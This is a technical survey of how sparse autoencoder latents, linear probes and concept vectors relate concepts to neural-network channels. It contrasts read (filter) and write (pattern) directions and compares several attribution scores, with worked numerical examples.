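$$\frac{\|\hat x - x\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2^2} \;-\; \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\Big[y_i \log z_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-z_i)\Big]$$

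The first term is the reconstruction error relative to the size of the activation. The second is the cross-entropy, which grows as a reserved latent's value $z_i$ moves away from its label $y_i$. A sigmoid keeps the latent values between 0 and 1 so that they can be compared with the labels. *Concept-SAE* (2025) also divides its latents into a supervised part and a free part.

The cross-entropy term contains no decoder weights, so the labels directly affect what a reserved latent reads, and only the reconstruction term trains its write weights.

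Härle and colleagues trained guided SAEs on the residual stream of Llama 3 8B, with 24,576 latents, of which 2,048 were active at a time. The labels covered toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as phone numbers. When a label applied to a whole text, every token received it. The toxicity latent was therefore trained to fire on the word "the" in a toxic comment as well as on the insult. This favours channels that carry the tone of the passage over channels that respond to particular words.

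To test whether a single latent represents a concept, they trained a decision tree to predict the label from the latents and recorded the accuracy of the best single latent. They then removed that latent and trained a new tree, whose accuracy falls to chance (50%) if no other latent represents the concept. The best latent averaged 86% accuracy in the guided SAEs and 70% in ordinary ones. In the guided SAEs, the best latent was the reserved one for all 26 concepts. Ordinary SAEs needed 41 latents on average to match its accuracy. An overall score that combines these tests, with a maximum of 1, was 0.27 for ordinary SAEs and 0.52 for guided ones.

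Their results also show a kind of leakage in the other direction, from the labelled latent into the free ones. One component of the score is twice the accuracy lost when the best latent is removed. It averaged 0.29 for guided SAEs, so accuracy fell by about 14 points, from 86% to 72%. The second-best latent therefore predicts the concept about as well as the best latent of an ordinary SAE. Supervision seems to have added a good detector without removing the concept from the other latents. An attribution based on the labelled latent alone would miss any channels the other latents use for the same concept. Härle and colleagues suggest adding a loss that discourages correlations between latents.

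This test requires labels for every concept it examines. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs no labels, so it can also be used to assess the free latents.

### Naming latents after training

The standard procedure for naming a latent found in training starts from examples. In the version described by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, researchers give a language model texts on which the latent is strongly active and texts on which it is not, and have it describe what the active ones have in common. To check this description, a language model marks which of a further set of texts contain the concept, and the researchers compare those marks with the latent's values. On speeches from the US Congress, this procedure produced names such as "North Dakota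 or its communities" and "A person named Katie or Kathryn".

The case for discovery is that an autoencoder can find concepts hardly anyone would have listed in advance, such as Katie. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful when people can't specify the concept beforehand. When people can, simpler methods that use labels tend to do as well or better. They cite a study of 113 classification tasks by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which classifiers trained on SAE latents did not beat classifiers trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

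Discovered concepts can also form a bottleneck. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, start from CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into the same vector space. They train an SAE on its image vectors and have a language model summarise the top images for each latent as a phrase. The language model also scores the phrases, and a filter drops those that are not visible in an image or that describe shortcuts, such as the background. From the rest, they select the phrases whose text vectors best rebuild the image vectors. They then use a variant of matching pursuit, the search method from the last section, to write each image as a weighted sum of a few of these text vectors. This variant refits all the chosen weights at each step. A linear classifier takes the sum as input. Across 11 image tasks, this method averaged 86.97% accuracy, against 87.38% for a linear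 classifier on the original image vectors.

That loss of accuracy is small, but two of the steps affect attribution. First, if CLIP recognises ships partly by the sea around them, the filter may remove "sea" from the list. The explanation then describes the new classifier, which uses only the remaining concepts, better than it describes CLIP. Second, the text vector of the concept's name replaces the direction that the SAE learned, so a wrong name changes the channel weights, which it would not do in an ordinary SAE.

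### When a latent stands for a concept

Naming goes from a latent to a concept, and supervision or searching goes from a concept to a latent. These need not lead to the same pairs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, make this precise by treating both as sets. A concept is the set of inputs that have it, and a latent corresponds to the set of inputs on which it is active. Several latents together correspond to the inputs on which all of them are active. They distinguish three levels of agreement:

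- Detection: the latents are active on every input that has the concept, and possibly on others.
- Separation: within the data, they are active on exactly the inputs that have the concept.
- Approximation: the region of activation space where they are active also fits the concept closely where there is no data.

Suppose a channel has the value 1 for small dogs, 2 for medium dogs and 3 for large dogs. A latent that is active above 0.5 detects "medium dog" but fires for all three sizes. No single ReLU latent can separate medium dogs from the others, because it is active on one side of a threshold, and any side that includes 2 also includes 1 or 3. Two latents can separate them together if one is active above 1.5 and the other below 2.5. Large dogs need only one latent, active above 2.5. That latent separates the concept but approximates it badly, because it is also active at 100, far from any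 dog in the data.

The two latents for medium dogs read from the same channel with opposite signs, so averaging their read weights gives zero for the only channel the concept depends on.

The same thing happens with real activations. On image vectors for ten object classes, the best single latent of a ReLU SAE identified tench, a kind of fish, with an F1 score of 0.446 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Requiring five latents to be active at once raised the score to 0.768. A single TopK latent often did better, because competition between latents already narrows the region where each is active.

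Zhang and colleagues then tested 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on concepts of the form "starts with the letter b". For each letter, they took the narrowest latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these latents matched their letter closely. The latent for b also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and the paper describes such latents as tracking roughly "the letter near the start". One rule written to describe the latent for b scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. A description can therefore score well on held-out tokens, the usual check, and still be wrong about most of what the latent does.

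### Two kinds of mistake about channels

Suppose that in a set of photographs, everyone with a beard wears a tie and nobody else does. Channel 1 carries "beard" and channel 2 carries "tie". A latent trained on the label "beard" can read from either channel or any mixture of the two, because all of them predict the label equally well. The latent has the right name, but its read weights may point to the wrong channel. An SAE trained without labels lowers its sparsity penalty by using one latent for both concepts, with write weights of 0.71 on each channel. Those weights are correct for the combination of beard and tie, but it is a mistake to name the latent "beard" after looking at the photographs that activate it most.

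The bird data has a version of this problem. To clean up noisy labels, Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, so every crow is labelled black-winged even if the photograph hides its wings. When the wings are hidden, a network can match the label only by recognising the crow from something else, such as its beak. The wing-colour neuron may then depend on channels unrelated to wings.

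Unlike discovered latents, a reserved latent keeps its place and intended meaning from one training seed to the next, so people can compare it across layers and models. This helps anyone with a definite question, such as which channels carry toxicity. Its read weights may be less stable, though, as the beard and tie examples show. The more serious objection to supervision is that a latent can learn to predict a label from any activation that contains the information, even if later layers don't use it. Discovery reduces that risk because the concepts don't come from an outside list. Some risk remains because training to minimize reconstruction loss leads latents to represent whatever varies in the activation, including parts that later layers don't use.

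Collecting photographs of beards without ties would help in both cases. Adding them to the supervised latent's training data would change its read weights. Showing them to whoever names the discovered latent would change its name, but its channel weights would stay the same until someone retrained the SAE.

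## Reading and writing: why a concept has two directions

Even a correctly named latent has two sets of channel weights. Its read weights are its row of the encoder matrix and form its read direction, while its write weights are its column of the decoder matrix and form its write direction. A channel can have a large read weight and a write weight of zero, or the reverse. The write direction comes from the SAE, so it is only an estimate of how the network itself put the concept into the activation.

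### Two channels with a shared disturbance

Suppose that a concept has strength $s$ and that something unrelated, with strength $n$, also varies from input to input. Channel 1 carries $s + n$ and channel 2 carries $n$:

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} s+n \\ n \end{pmatrix} = s\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + n\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The write direction of $s$ is (1, 0) and the write direction of $n$ is (1, 1). Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 gives $s$, so the read direction of $s$ is (1, −1). With $s = 2$ and $n = 5$, the activation is (7, 5) and the reading is 7 − 5 = 2. Channel 2 contains none of $s$, but it counts as much in the reading as channel 1 because it measures the disturbance $n$. Reading $s$ along its write direction would give 7, the sum of $s$ and $n$.

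Channel 2 alone is enough to read $n$, so the read direction for $n$ is (0, 1). Channel 1 also carries all of $n$, but its read weight is zero. Locating concepts by their read weights would therefore place $s$ partly in channel 2, which carries none of it, and would miss that channel 1 carries $n$.

The same calculation works for any number of concepts, as long as there are as many channels as concepts and no write direction is a combination of the others. Put the write directions into the columns of a matrix $A$ and the strengths into a vector $f$, so that $x = Af$. Then $f = A^{-1}x$, and the read directions are the rows of the inverse:

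$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Because $A^{-1}A$ is the identity matrix, a concept's read direction has a dot product of 1 with its own write direction and 0 with every other concept's, which makes it perpendicular to those others. Changing the direction in which the network writes $n$ therefore changes how to read $s$. If the network wrote $n$ along (1, 2), the read direction of $s$ would become (1, −0.5), even though the write direction of $s$ had stayed the same.

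Changing the write direction of $s$ itself has less effect. If $s$ also wrote to channel 2 at half strength, its write direction would be (1, 0.5) and its read direction would be (2, −2), which is longer but points the same way. So a read direction proportional to (1, −1) is consistent with a concept that writes only to channel 1 or to both channels.

The read and write directions are the same when the write directions are orthonormal, meaning perpendicular to each other and of length 1. $A^{-1}$ then equals the transpose $A^\top$, whose rows are the columns of $A$. If the write directions are perpendicular but have other lengths, each read direction still points the same way as its write direction.

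In superposition there are more concepts than channels, so $A$ has no inverse. Linear readings alone cannot recover every concept exactly, and the nonlinear step has to deal with the remaining error. The earlier example of three concepts in two channels used the same three directions for reading and writing. Each concept's read and write directions can therefore be identical even when the write directions of different concepts overlap, if the overlaps are symmetric and the ReLU removes the resulting interference.

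### Filters and patterns

Brain-imaging researchers encountered this problem before interpretability researchers did. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the read direction an extraction filter and the write direction an activation pattern. Their channels are electrodes on the scalp or small volumes of tissue in a brain scan. Their first example is the one above, with a signal such as a heartbeat as the disturbance. They warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and leave the tissue that needed removing.

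In their second example, the uninformative channel has the larger weight. Channel 1 averages 1.5 in one experimental condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages zero in both. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The correlation with the condition is 0.83 for channel 1 and 0.04 for channel 2. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition. Neither the size nor the sign of a read weight shows how a channel relates to the concept.

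Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for converting a filter into a pattern. If $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels (how much each one varies and how they vary together), $w$ is the filter and $\hat s = w^\top x$ is the reading, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}$$

In the two-channel example, with $s$ and $n$ independent, this gives

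$$\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2 & \sigma_n^2\\ \sigma_n^2 & \sigma_n^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\sigma_s^2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing by $\sigma_s^2$, the variance of the reading, leaves (1, 0), the write direction of $s$. The formula also shows that a filter can safely be read as a pattern if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because $\Sigma_x$ then multiplies every weight by the same number and the two directions are the same.

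Unequal noise is enough to make the reading and writing directions differ, even with no shared disturbance. Suppose a concept writes equally to two channels, along (1, 1), and the channels have independent noise with variances 1 and 9. The best linear reading gives the cleaner channel nine times the weight of the other, so it points along (1, 1/9). The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.78.

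Haufe and colleagues show that the formula for the pattern also gives the weights that reconstruct the channels from the readings with the least squared error. An SAE's decoder solves the same problem, so if the codes are fixed and the column lengths are unconstrained, the decoder weights with the lowest reconstruction error are the latents' patterns. This is a good reason to look at the write weights to find where a concept shows up.

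However, the pattern describes whatever the latent tracks, so it can be wrong for the concept someone has in mind. If $s$ and $n$ have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the covariance of the channels with $s$ is proportional to (1.5, 0.5). A pattern computed from $s$ alone would give channel 2 a third of the weight of channel 1, although channel 2 does not contain $s$. Fitting $s$ and $n$ together again gives (1, 0) and (1, 1), respectively. Write weights are therefore reliable to the extent that the other latents account for everything that tends to occur with the concept. If beards and ties always occur together, fitting them together can't separate their write weights.

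*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), a review of brain-imaging methods, suggests a more cautious remedy, interpreting only a model's accuracy and not its weights. This avoids the mistake but leaves open which channels are involved.

The choice between the two directions matters when removing a concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that projecting out the filter leaves information about the concept that another linear reading can detect, while projecting out the pattern leaves none. In the two-channel example, removing the component along (1, −1) turns the activation into $(s/2 + n,\; s/2 + n)$. Half of $s$ stays in channel 1, and the other half moves into channel 2, which had none before. Removing the component along (1, 0) gives $(0, n)$, which contains no $s$ but also loses the $n$ in channel 1.

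LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, uses both directions. It reads the concept with the filter and subtracts that amount along the pattern. Here this gives $(n, n)$, which removes the concept and leaves the disturbance unchanged. Switching off an SAE latent works the same way, by subtracting the latent's value times its write direction.

### Concept vectors in image classifiers

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) brought the distinction into deep learning in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, using the same two-channel example. They stress that the disturbances largely determine the direction of a linear model's weights. The exception is unstructured noise that is equally strong in all directions. No choice of weights can cancel such noise, so the shortest weight vector that gives the right reading points along the signal.

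To find out which situation holds in a real network, they compared two estimates of the signal's direction in the input to every neuron of the image classifier VGG16. One was the neuron's own weight vector, and the other was a direction learned from data. With a good estimate, little information about the neuron's output is left in the input once the estimated signal is removed. The learned direction captured more of this information than the weight vector, which suggests that VGG16's weights do a good deal of cancelling.

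The same issue affects concept activation vectors (CAVs), a common way of finding a concept's direction from labelled examples. People usually train a linear classifier to separate activations with the concept from those without it, then take the classifier's weights, which are a filter, as the direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the pattern, which for a yes-or-no label is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

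One study compared patterns and filters on images where the researchers controlled the concept. In one case, they added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a set of skin photographs. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the patterns were closer to the true direction, while the filters were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The first result partly follows from how the true direction is defined, which is by comparing activations with and without the concept. Looking at individual channels is more informative. The channels with the largest weights in the timestamp's pattern responded to timestamps, while the filter's top channels included unrelated ones.

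Filters are also a weak guide to channels because they depend on each channel's scale. If a channel's values become 1,000 times larger, the classifier can use it with only about a thousandth of the weight, while the pattern entry grows with the channel. A small read weight may therefore belong to an important channel with large values.

Mistaking a filter for a pattern can also produce a false claim about what the network does. A test called TCAV takes the dot product of the concept vector and the gradient of a class score (how the score changes as each channel rises). If the class score in the two-channel example equals channel 2, its gradient is $(0,1)$. Raising $s$ changes only channel 1, so it can't affect this score. The write direction correctly gives $(0,1)\cdot(1,0) = 0$, but the classifier weights give $(0,1)\cdot(1,-1) = -1$, which wrongly implies that the concept lowers the class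 score.

### Learning the two directions as a pair

CAVs need labels. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, find both directions without them. They treat the activation at position $p$ in an image as a sum of concepts, disturbances and a constant:

$$x_p = S\alpha_p + D\beta_p + c$$

The columns of $S$ are the concepts' write directions, and $\alpha_p$ contains their strengths. The columns of $D$ are the directions of the disturbances, and $\beta_p$ contains their strengths. The term $c$ is the same for every $p$.

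The method starts from the read directions. Each concept $i$ has a detector that computes $z_{p,i} = w_i^\top x_p$ and compares it with a threshold. Training pushes the detectors to be clearly on or off and allows only a few to be on at any position. Unlike an SAE, the detectors are not trained to reconstruct the activation.

Doumanoglou and colleagues then compute the write direction with the covariance formula, using only the positions where the concept's own detector is on. They assume that concept strengths vary independently there. Using all positions would, for example, mix part of the "tree" direction into the "car" direction, because these concepts exclude each other and their strengths are therefore negatively correlated.

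Training the directions involves two further losses. The first penalises overlap between a concept's read direction and the write directions of the other concepts. In the square case, $A^{-1}A = I$ makes this overlap zero. The second moves each activation to a point where every detector's output is inconclusive, then trains the directions to make the network's prediction there as uncertain as possible. The idea is that if the detectors track what the network relies on, removing their evidence should leave the network with no basis for a prediction.

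On synthetic data with eight channels, three concepts and two disturbances, the method found all three concepts and recovered their write directions almost perfectly. The typical error in the strengths, which ranged from 0 to 5, was 0.06. Without the overlap penalty, the error was 0.31 and the write directions were less accurate.

The true directions in a real network are unknown, so the researchers tested the learned ones indirectly. They took an image that contains a concept, changed its pixels step by step to increase the detector's reading, and recorded the direction in which the activation moved. In the classifiers ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the write directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that direction. This is decent evidence that the paired read and write directions belong together, though 0.7 is a loose threshold. Directions learned without the overlap penalty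 passed about as often, so the result doesn't support the penalty.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared the detectors with single channels in the last convolutional layer of five networks. In ResNet18, they tested 512 detectors against 512 channels on images with labelled regions. The detectors had an average precision of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for single channels. Both missed most instances of their concepts, with a recall of about 0.20. The learned directions had slightly less effect on the network's predictions than single channels did (0.63 against 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1). Only in VGG16 did they have more effect than all the alternatives. The researchers suggest that purer directions score lower on this measure because a direction that mixes several concepts affects more classes.

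Calculating how much a concept at one place in the image adds to a class score requires both its read direction and its write direction. The dot product of the class's weights with the write direction gives the effect of one unit of the concept on the score. The read direction gives the number of units at that place, relative to a baseline. Multiplying the two gives the contribution.

The names in this work are the reverse of those in the SAE literature. Its "decoding" direction corresponds to the SAE's encoder, and its "encoding" direction to the SAE's decoder. In brain imaging and in this vision work, the network encodes a concept in its activation and an observer decodes it. An SAE's encoder takes the activation as input and produces the code, so it performs the step that this work calls decoding.

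| Source | Read direction | Write direction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE literature | encoder row | decoder column |
| Haufe and colleagues | extraction filter | activation pattern |
| Pahde and colleagues | filter-CAV | pattern-CAV |
| Doumanoglou and colleagues | decoding direction, or filter | encoding direction, or signal vector |

### How similar the two directions are in trained SAEs

Researchers usually compare a latent's read and write directions by taking the cosine similarity between its encoder row and its decoder column. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average of 0.57. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports an average of about 0.8 for SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 9B, with about 0.55 in the early layers. It reports much lower values for Llama 3.1 8B. Two random directions in a space with thousands of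 dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, so the read and write directions are clearly related.

Cosines of 0.8 and 0.57 still leave a lot of room for the read and write channels to differ. The square of the cosine is the share of the squared read weights that lies along the write direction. That share is 64% at 0.8 but only 32% at 0.57, where the other two thirds or so lie in directions the latent doesn't write to.

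The cancelling of overlaps explains at least part of this mismatch. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings* also finds that a latent's read and write directions tend to be less similar when its write direction is close to another latent's, as expected from the inverse-matrix argument. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) calls the mismatch natural and benign, arguing that the encoder determines when a latent fires and the decoder determines what it represents. It supports using the decoder to interpret latents by reporting that those with similar write directions tend to have similar descriptions, although the rank correlation is moderate (0.42).

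A latent's write direction doesn't determine when it fires. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that two latents can have similar write directions but fire on different inputs, or fire together but write in different directions, even if the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. Matching latents across training seeds by their decoder columns alone can therefore pair latents that fire on different inputs.

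A low similarity might also mean that a latent responds to one thing and promotes another. Liu and Deng compare each read direction with the model's input embeddings to see which tokens would activate the latent, and each write direction with the output matrix to see which next tokens it makes more likely. In Llama, many latents in the early layers read from a coherent group of tokens, but almost none do after the first third of the network. Latents that write to a coherent group are nearly absent in the first layers and make up more than half of the final layer.

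This isn't a clean measure of how far reading and writing diverge, because Llama uses different matrices for input and output tokens. A latent with identical read and write directions could get two different lists. Gemma 2 uses one matrix for both, and the two comparisons gave similar results there at every depth.

Liu and Deng tested the write side by switching latents off. Switching off a latent that wrote to a coherent group of tokens changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Switching off a comparison latent with a write direction of similar length changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. They point out that this doesn't validate the read side, since switching off a latent affects the output only by removing what it writes.

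A high similarity is just as ambiguous. It may mean the concept's write direction is nearly perpendicular to the others, or that the overlaps are symmetric, as with the three concepts in two channels. It may also come from training, because some SAEs force the two directions to be equal or add a loss that pulls them together. And it doesn't mean the concept uses few channels, since a latent that reads and writes equally across 1,000 channels has a similarity of 1.

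Feature absorption is the hardest case for this measure, because no measure computed from the read and write weights alone can distinguish it from a useful correction. In the earlier example with "animal" in channel 1 and "elephant" in channel 2, the two latents that the sparsity penalty favoured have the same read and write directions as $s$ and $n$ above, up to scale. The cosine similarity is 0.71 for both latents. The negative weight on channel 2 removes a real disturbance and makes the reading correct for $s$ and $n$, but in the elephant example it stops the animal latent from firing on elephants, which are animals.

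## What it means to attribute a concept to a channel

A latent has one read weight and one write weight per channel, but a weight alone doesn't determine how much a concept depends on a channel. Dependence could mean how strongly the latent's weights connect it to the channel, how much of the latent's value came from the channel on a particular photograph, or what would change if the channel were missing. These measures can give very different results, even about which channel matters most.

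### One channel or many

The simplest attribution gives each concept a single channel. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this on image classifiers, using pictures labelled for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each channel, they took the positions where its value was in the top 0.5% and compared this region with the labelled region for each concept. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover. A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass it with only 8 pixels in common. The score also doesn't use the network's weights, so it shows where a channel is active but not what reads from or writes to it.

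Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, asked whether one channel is enough. For each concept, they learned a weight $w_k$ for every channel of a layer in the classifier AlexNet, so that a weighted sum would mark the concept's region:

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[x_k > T_k]\Big)$$

The bracket equals 1 where channel $k$ exceeds its top-0.5% threshold $T_k$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. In the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels, the combination marked regions at least as well as the best single channel for 76% of concepts. When the task was only deciding whether an image contained the concept, the figure was 88%. Most failures involved very small objects or concepts with few training examples.

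Fong and Vedaldi then kept only the channels with the largest weights and retrained. Marking where a concept appears in an image worked best with 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Later work, such as *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), uses the 16-channel version as a baseline. Concepts also share channels. For example, one channel in the last convolutional layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

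Fong and Vedaldi proposed measuring channel $k$'s contribution to a concept by its share of the total weight, $|w_k| / \sum_j |w_j|$. This suits their region-marking task because every channel enters the weighted sum as 0 or 1, which puts the weights on a common scale. An SAE reads the raw channel values, which can have very different sizes, so its weights may not be on a common scale.

### Four scores

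Let $w_j$ be a latent's read weight for channel $j$, $d_j$ its write weight, $z$ its value and $y$ one of the network's outputs, such as the score for a class. There are four common ways to score the channel:

| Score | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Weight share | $\lvert w_j\rvert / \sum_k \lvert w_k\rvert$ | $\lvert d_j\rvert / \sum_k \lvert d_k\rvert$ |
| Contribution | $w_j x_j$ | $z\,d_j$ |
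| Gradient effect | $\partial z/\partial x_j$ | $d_j \cdot \partial y/\partial x_j$ |
| Ablation effect | change in $z$ after replacing $x_j$ with zero or its average | change in $y$ after removing $z\,d_j$ from channel $j$ |

Weight share describes the SAE's connections and requires no data. A channel's contribution is its term, $w_j x_j$, in the sum that gives the latent's value on a particular input. Averaging $|w_j x_j|$ over many inputs gives the contribution's typical size.

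On the write side, the same $z$ multiplies all of a latent's write weights, so its contributions are split across channels in the same proportions as those weights. Comparing each contribution with its channel's typical size gives information that the weights alone do not. Suppose a latent has write weights (0.1, 1) and the two channels have typical sizes of 0.1 and 10. Channel 2 has 91% of the total write weight. But when $z = 1$, the contribution to channel 1 equals that channel's typical size, while the contribution to channel 2 is only a tenth of that channel's typical size.

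The gradient effect is the change per unit for a very small increase. For reading, it is $w_j$ when the latent is active and zero when it is off. For writing, it also depends on what the rest of the network does with the channel. If $y = 20x_1 + x_2$, one unit of the latent above raises $y$ by 2 through channel 1 and by 1 through channel 2. Channel 1 therefore carries two thirds of the effect, although it has only 9% of the write weight.

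Ablation measures the effect of removing a channel's value or the latent's contribution to it. Switching off the whole latent combines the effects of all channels, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

### How far the scores disagree

Consider a latent with read weights (2.0, 0.1) and a bias of −1.1. On a typical input, the two channels have the values 0.1 and 10. Their contributions are 0.2 and 1.0, so the latent's value is 0.2 + 1.0 − 1.1 = 0.1. Setting either channel to zero switches the latent off, which lowers its value by 0.1 in both cases. As percentages, the four scores are:

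| Score | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight share | 95% | 5% |
| Contribution | 17% | 83% |
| Gradient effect | 95% | 5% |
| Ablation to zero | 50% | 50% |

All four are correct. One unit of channel 1 changes the latent 20 times as much as one unit of channel 2, but channel 2 is 100 times larger. Ablation gives a tie because both channels are necessary for the latent to exceed its threshold.

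*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement between attribution methods as a problem to reduce. It applies six methods to a language model that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease and trains a second model to match a weighted average of the results. This can make attributions more stable, but not easier to interpret. For example, the average of 95% and 17% is 56%, which is neither channel 1's share of the weights nor its share of the latent's value.

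### Outlier channels

A channel with a typical size of 10 might swing between −10 and 10, or it might stay at 10 on every input. In the second case, it adds 1.0 to the latent every time, just as a larger bias would. Its contribution is still 83%, even though its value provides no information about whether the concept is present.

Replacing the channel with its average instead of zero solves this, because a constant channel then has no effect. Caples and Neuhaus give the same reason for using averages when they ablate latents. In a task where every example is Python code, latents for "is Python" are always active. Setting them to zero would make them look essential, although they don't help distinguish the examples. The equivalent fix for read weights is to multiply each weight by its channel's standard deviation. If both channels in the example have a standard deviation of 0.1, their shares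 return to 95% and 5%.

Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* discusses Tim Dettmers's finding that a few residual-stream coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Anthropic ruled out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision as causes and provisionally attributed the large values to the Adam optimiser. *From Attention to Activation* also identifies optimisers like Adam as the main cause. Any score based on raw channel values in these models will tend to rank the same few channels highly for many unrelated concepts.

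### Negative weights

Some channels lower a latent's value, so each channel's share of that value depends on how negative contributions are counted. The two-channel example in the previous section had read weights (1, −1), with the concept only in channel 1 and a shared disturbance in both. On the activation (7, 5), the contributions are 7 and −5, and the latent's value is 2. Dividing each contribution by the latent's value gives shares of 350% and −250%. Using the contributions' absolute values instead gives 58% and 42%, and ignoring negative contributions gives 100% and 0%.

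Setting channel 2 to zero raises the latent from 2 to 7, so the latent depends on the channel, but not because the channel holds 42% of the concept. Reporting the signs at least shows that the channel lowers the latent's value.

### Redundant channels

If two channels always have the same value, a latent can read them with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2) and produce the same output, although channel 1's share of the weight ranges from 0% to 100%. The write weights can't vary this way, because the SAE has to write to both channels to reconstruct them.

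Redundancy in the network itself causes a different problem, because single ablations and gradients can both miss channels that affect the output together. Suppose an output is $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and both channels equal 1. Setting either to zero leaves $y$ at 1, so single ablations give both channels a score of zero. Their gradients are also zero, because a slight change in either channel doesn't affect the output. Yet setting both to zero lowers $y$ from 1 to 0.

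Integrated gradients handle this case by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual activation. With a baseline of zero, the score for channel $j$ is

$$x_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y(\alpha x)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, both gradients are 1 during the first half of the path, while the sum is below 1, and 0 after that. Each channel gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to the total change in $y$, a property called completeness that holds for any path of this kind. The equal split is still partly a convention, because the channels are interchangeable and either one alone is enough to produce the output.

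### Rotated coordinates

The residual stream poses a more basic problem, since rotating it together with the weights that read from and write to it leaves the model's answers unchanged. Suppose that a latent reads only channel 1, with weights (1, 0), and the activation is (3, 1), so the two channels contribute 3 and 0 to the latent's value. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the read weights are (0.71, 0.71), the activation is (1.41, 2.83) and the contributions are 1 and 2. The latent's value is still 3, but channel 1 now contributes a third of it instead of all of it. Gradient and single-channel ablation scores change in the same way.

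In convolutional layers, there is a stronger case for attributing concepts to the native channels. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and counted how many different concepts still had a detector. The number fell by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information. For vision networks, this result counts against the earlier finding that random combinations of channels are as interpretable as single channels.

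For a residual stream, one solution is to attribute latents to parts of the model that don't depend on the choice of axes. Liu and Deng's weight-based account uses tokens and attention heads. Its basic score is the dot product of a latent's direction and a direction in the model's weights. Leaving normalisation aside, rotating the model rotates both directions together, so their dot product stays the same.

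### Weight-based scores for tokens and attention heads

As described in the previous section, Liu and Deng compare a latent's read direction with input tokens and its write direction with output tokens. To decide whether the ten highest-scoring tokens form a coherent group, they check how similar the tokens are in spelling, how similar they are in the model's embeddings, and whether a few tokens dominate the scores. For write directions, the cut-off for each test is the median value in a layer two thirds of the way through the model.

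On average, 24% of latents per layer passed all three tests in Gemma 2 2B, 26% in Gemma 2 9B and 21% in Llama 3.1 8B. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs. For Gemma 2 9B, using the 25th percentile instead of the median raises the figure to about 50%, and using the 75th lowers it to 10%. The pattern across layers changes much less, and its rank correlation with the original pattern is at least 0.95 at every other cut-off in that range. A second language model, shown only each latent's top five tokens, largely agreed with the classification, but this check left out borderline cases because it included only latents that passed or failed all three tests.

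A latent without a coherent group of tokens may still affect attention. An attention head computes a query and a key for each token, and a token takes more information from tokens whose keys match its query. Liu and Deng passed every latent's write direction through the query and key matrices of the next layer, calculated how well each latent's query matched each latent's key, and converted each query's matches into shares of attention that add up to 1. If ten keys together received more than 95% of a latent's attention in at least one head, they called the latent a query specialist. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of latents were query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama 3.1 8B.

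To test these predictions, they switched off up to 100 specialists per layer and compared each with a non-specialist that was active on the same token and had a write direction of nearly the same length. Depending on the layer, the specialist changed the head's attention more in 93% to 100% of pairs, and the median ratio of the two effects ranged from 43 to 2,161. This is strong evidence that write weights can predict what a latent does in the next layer.

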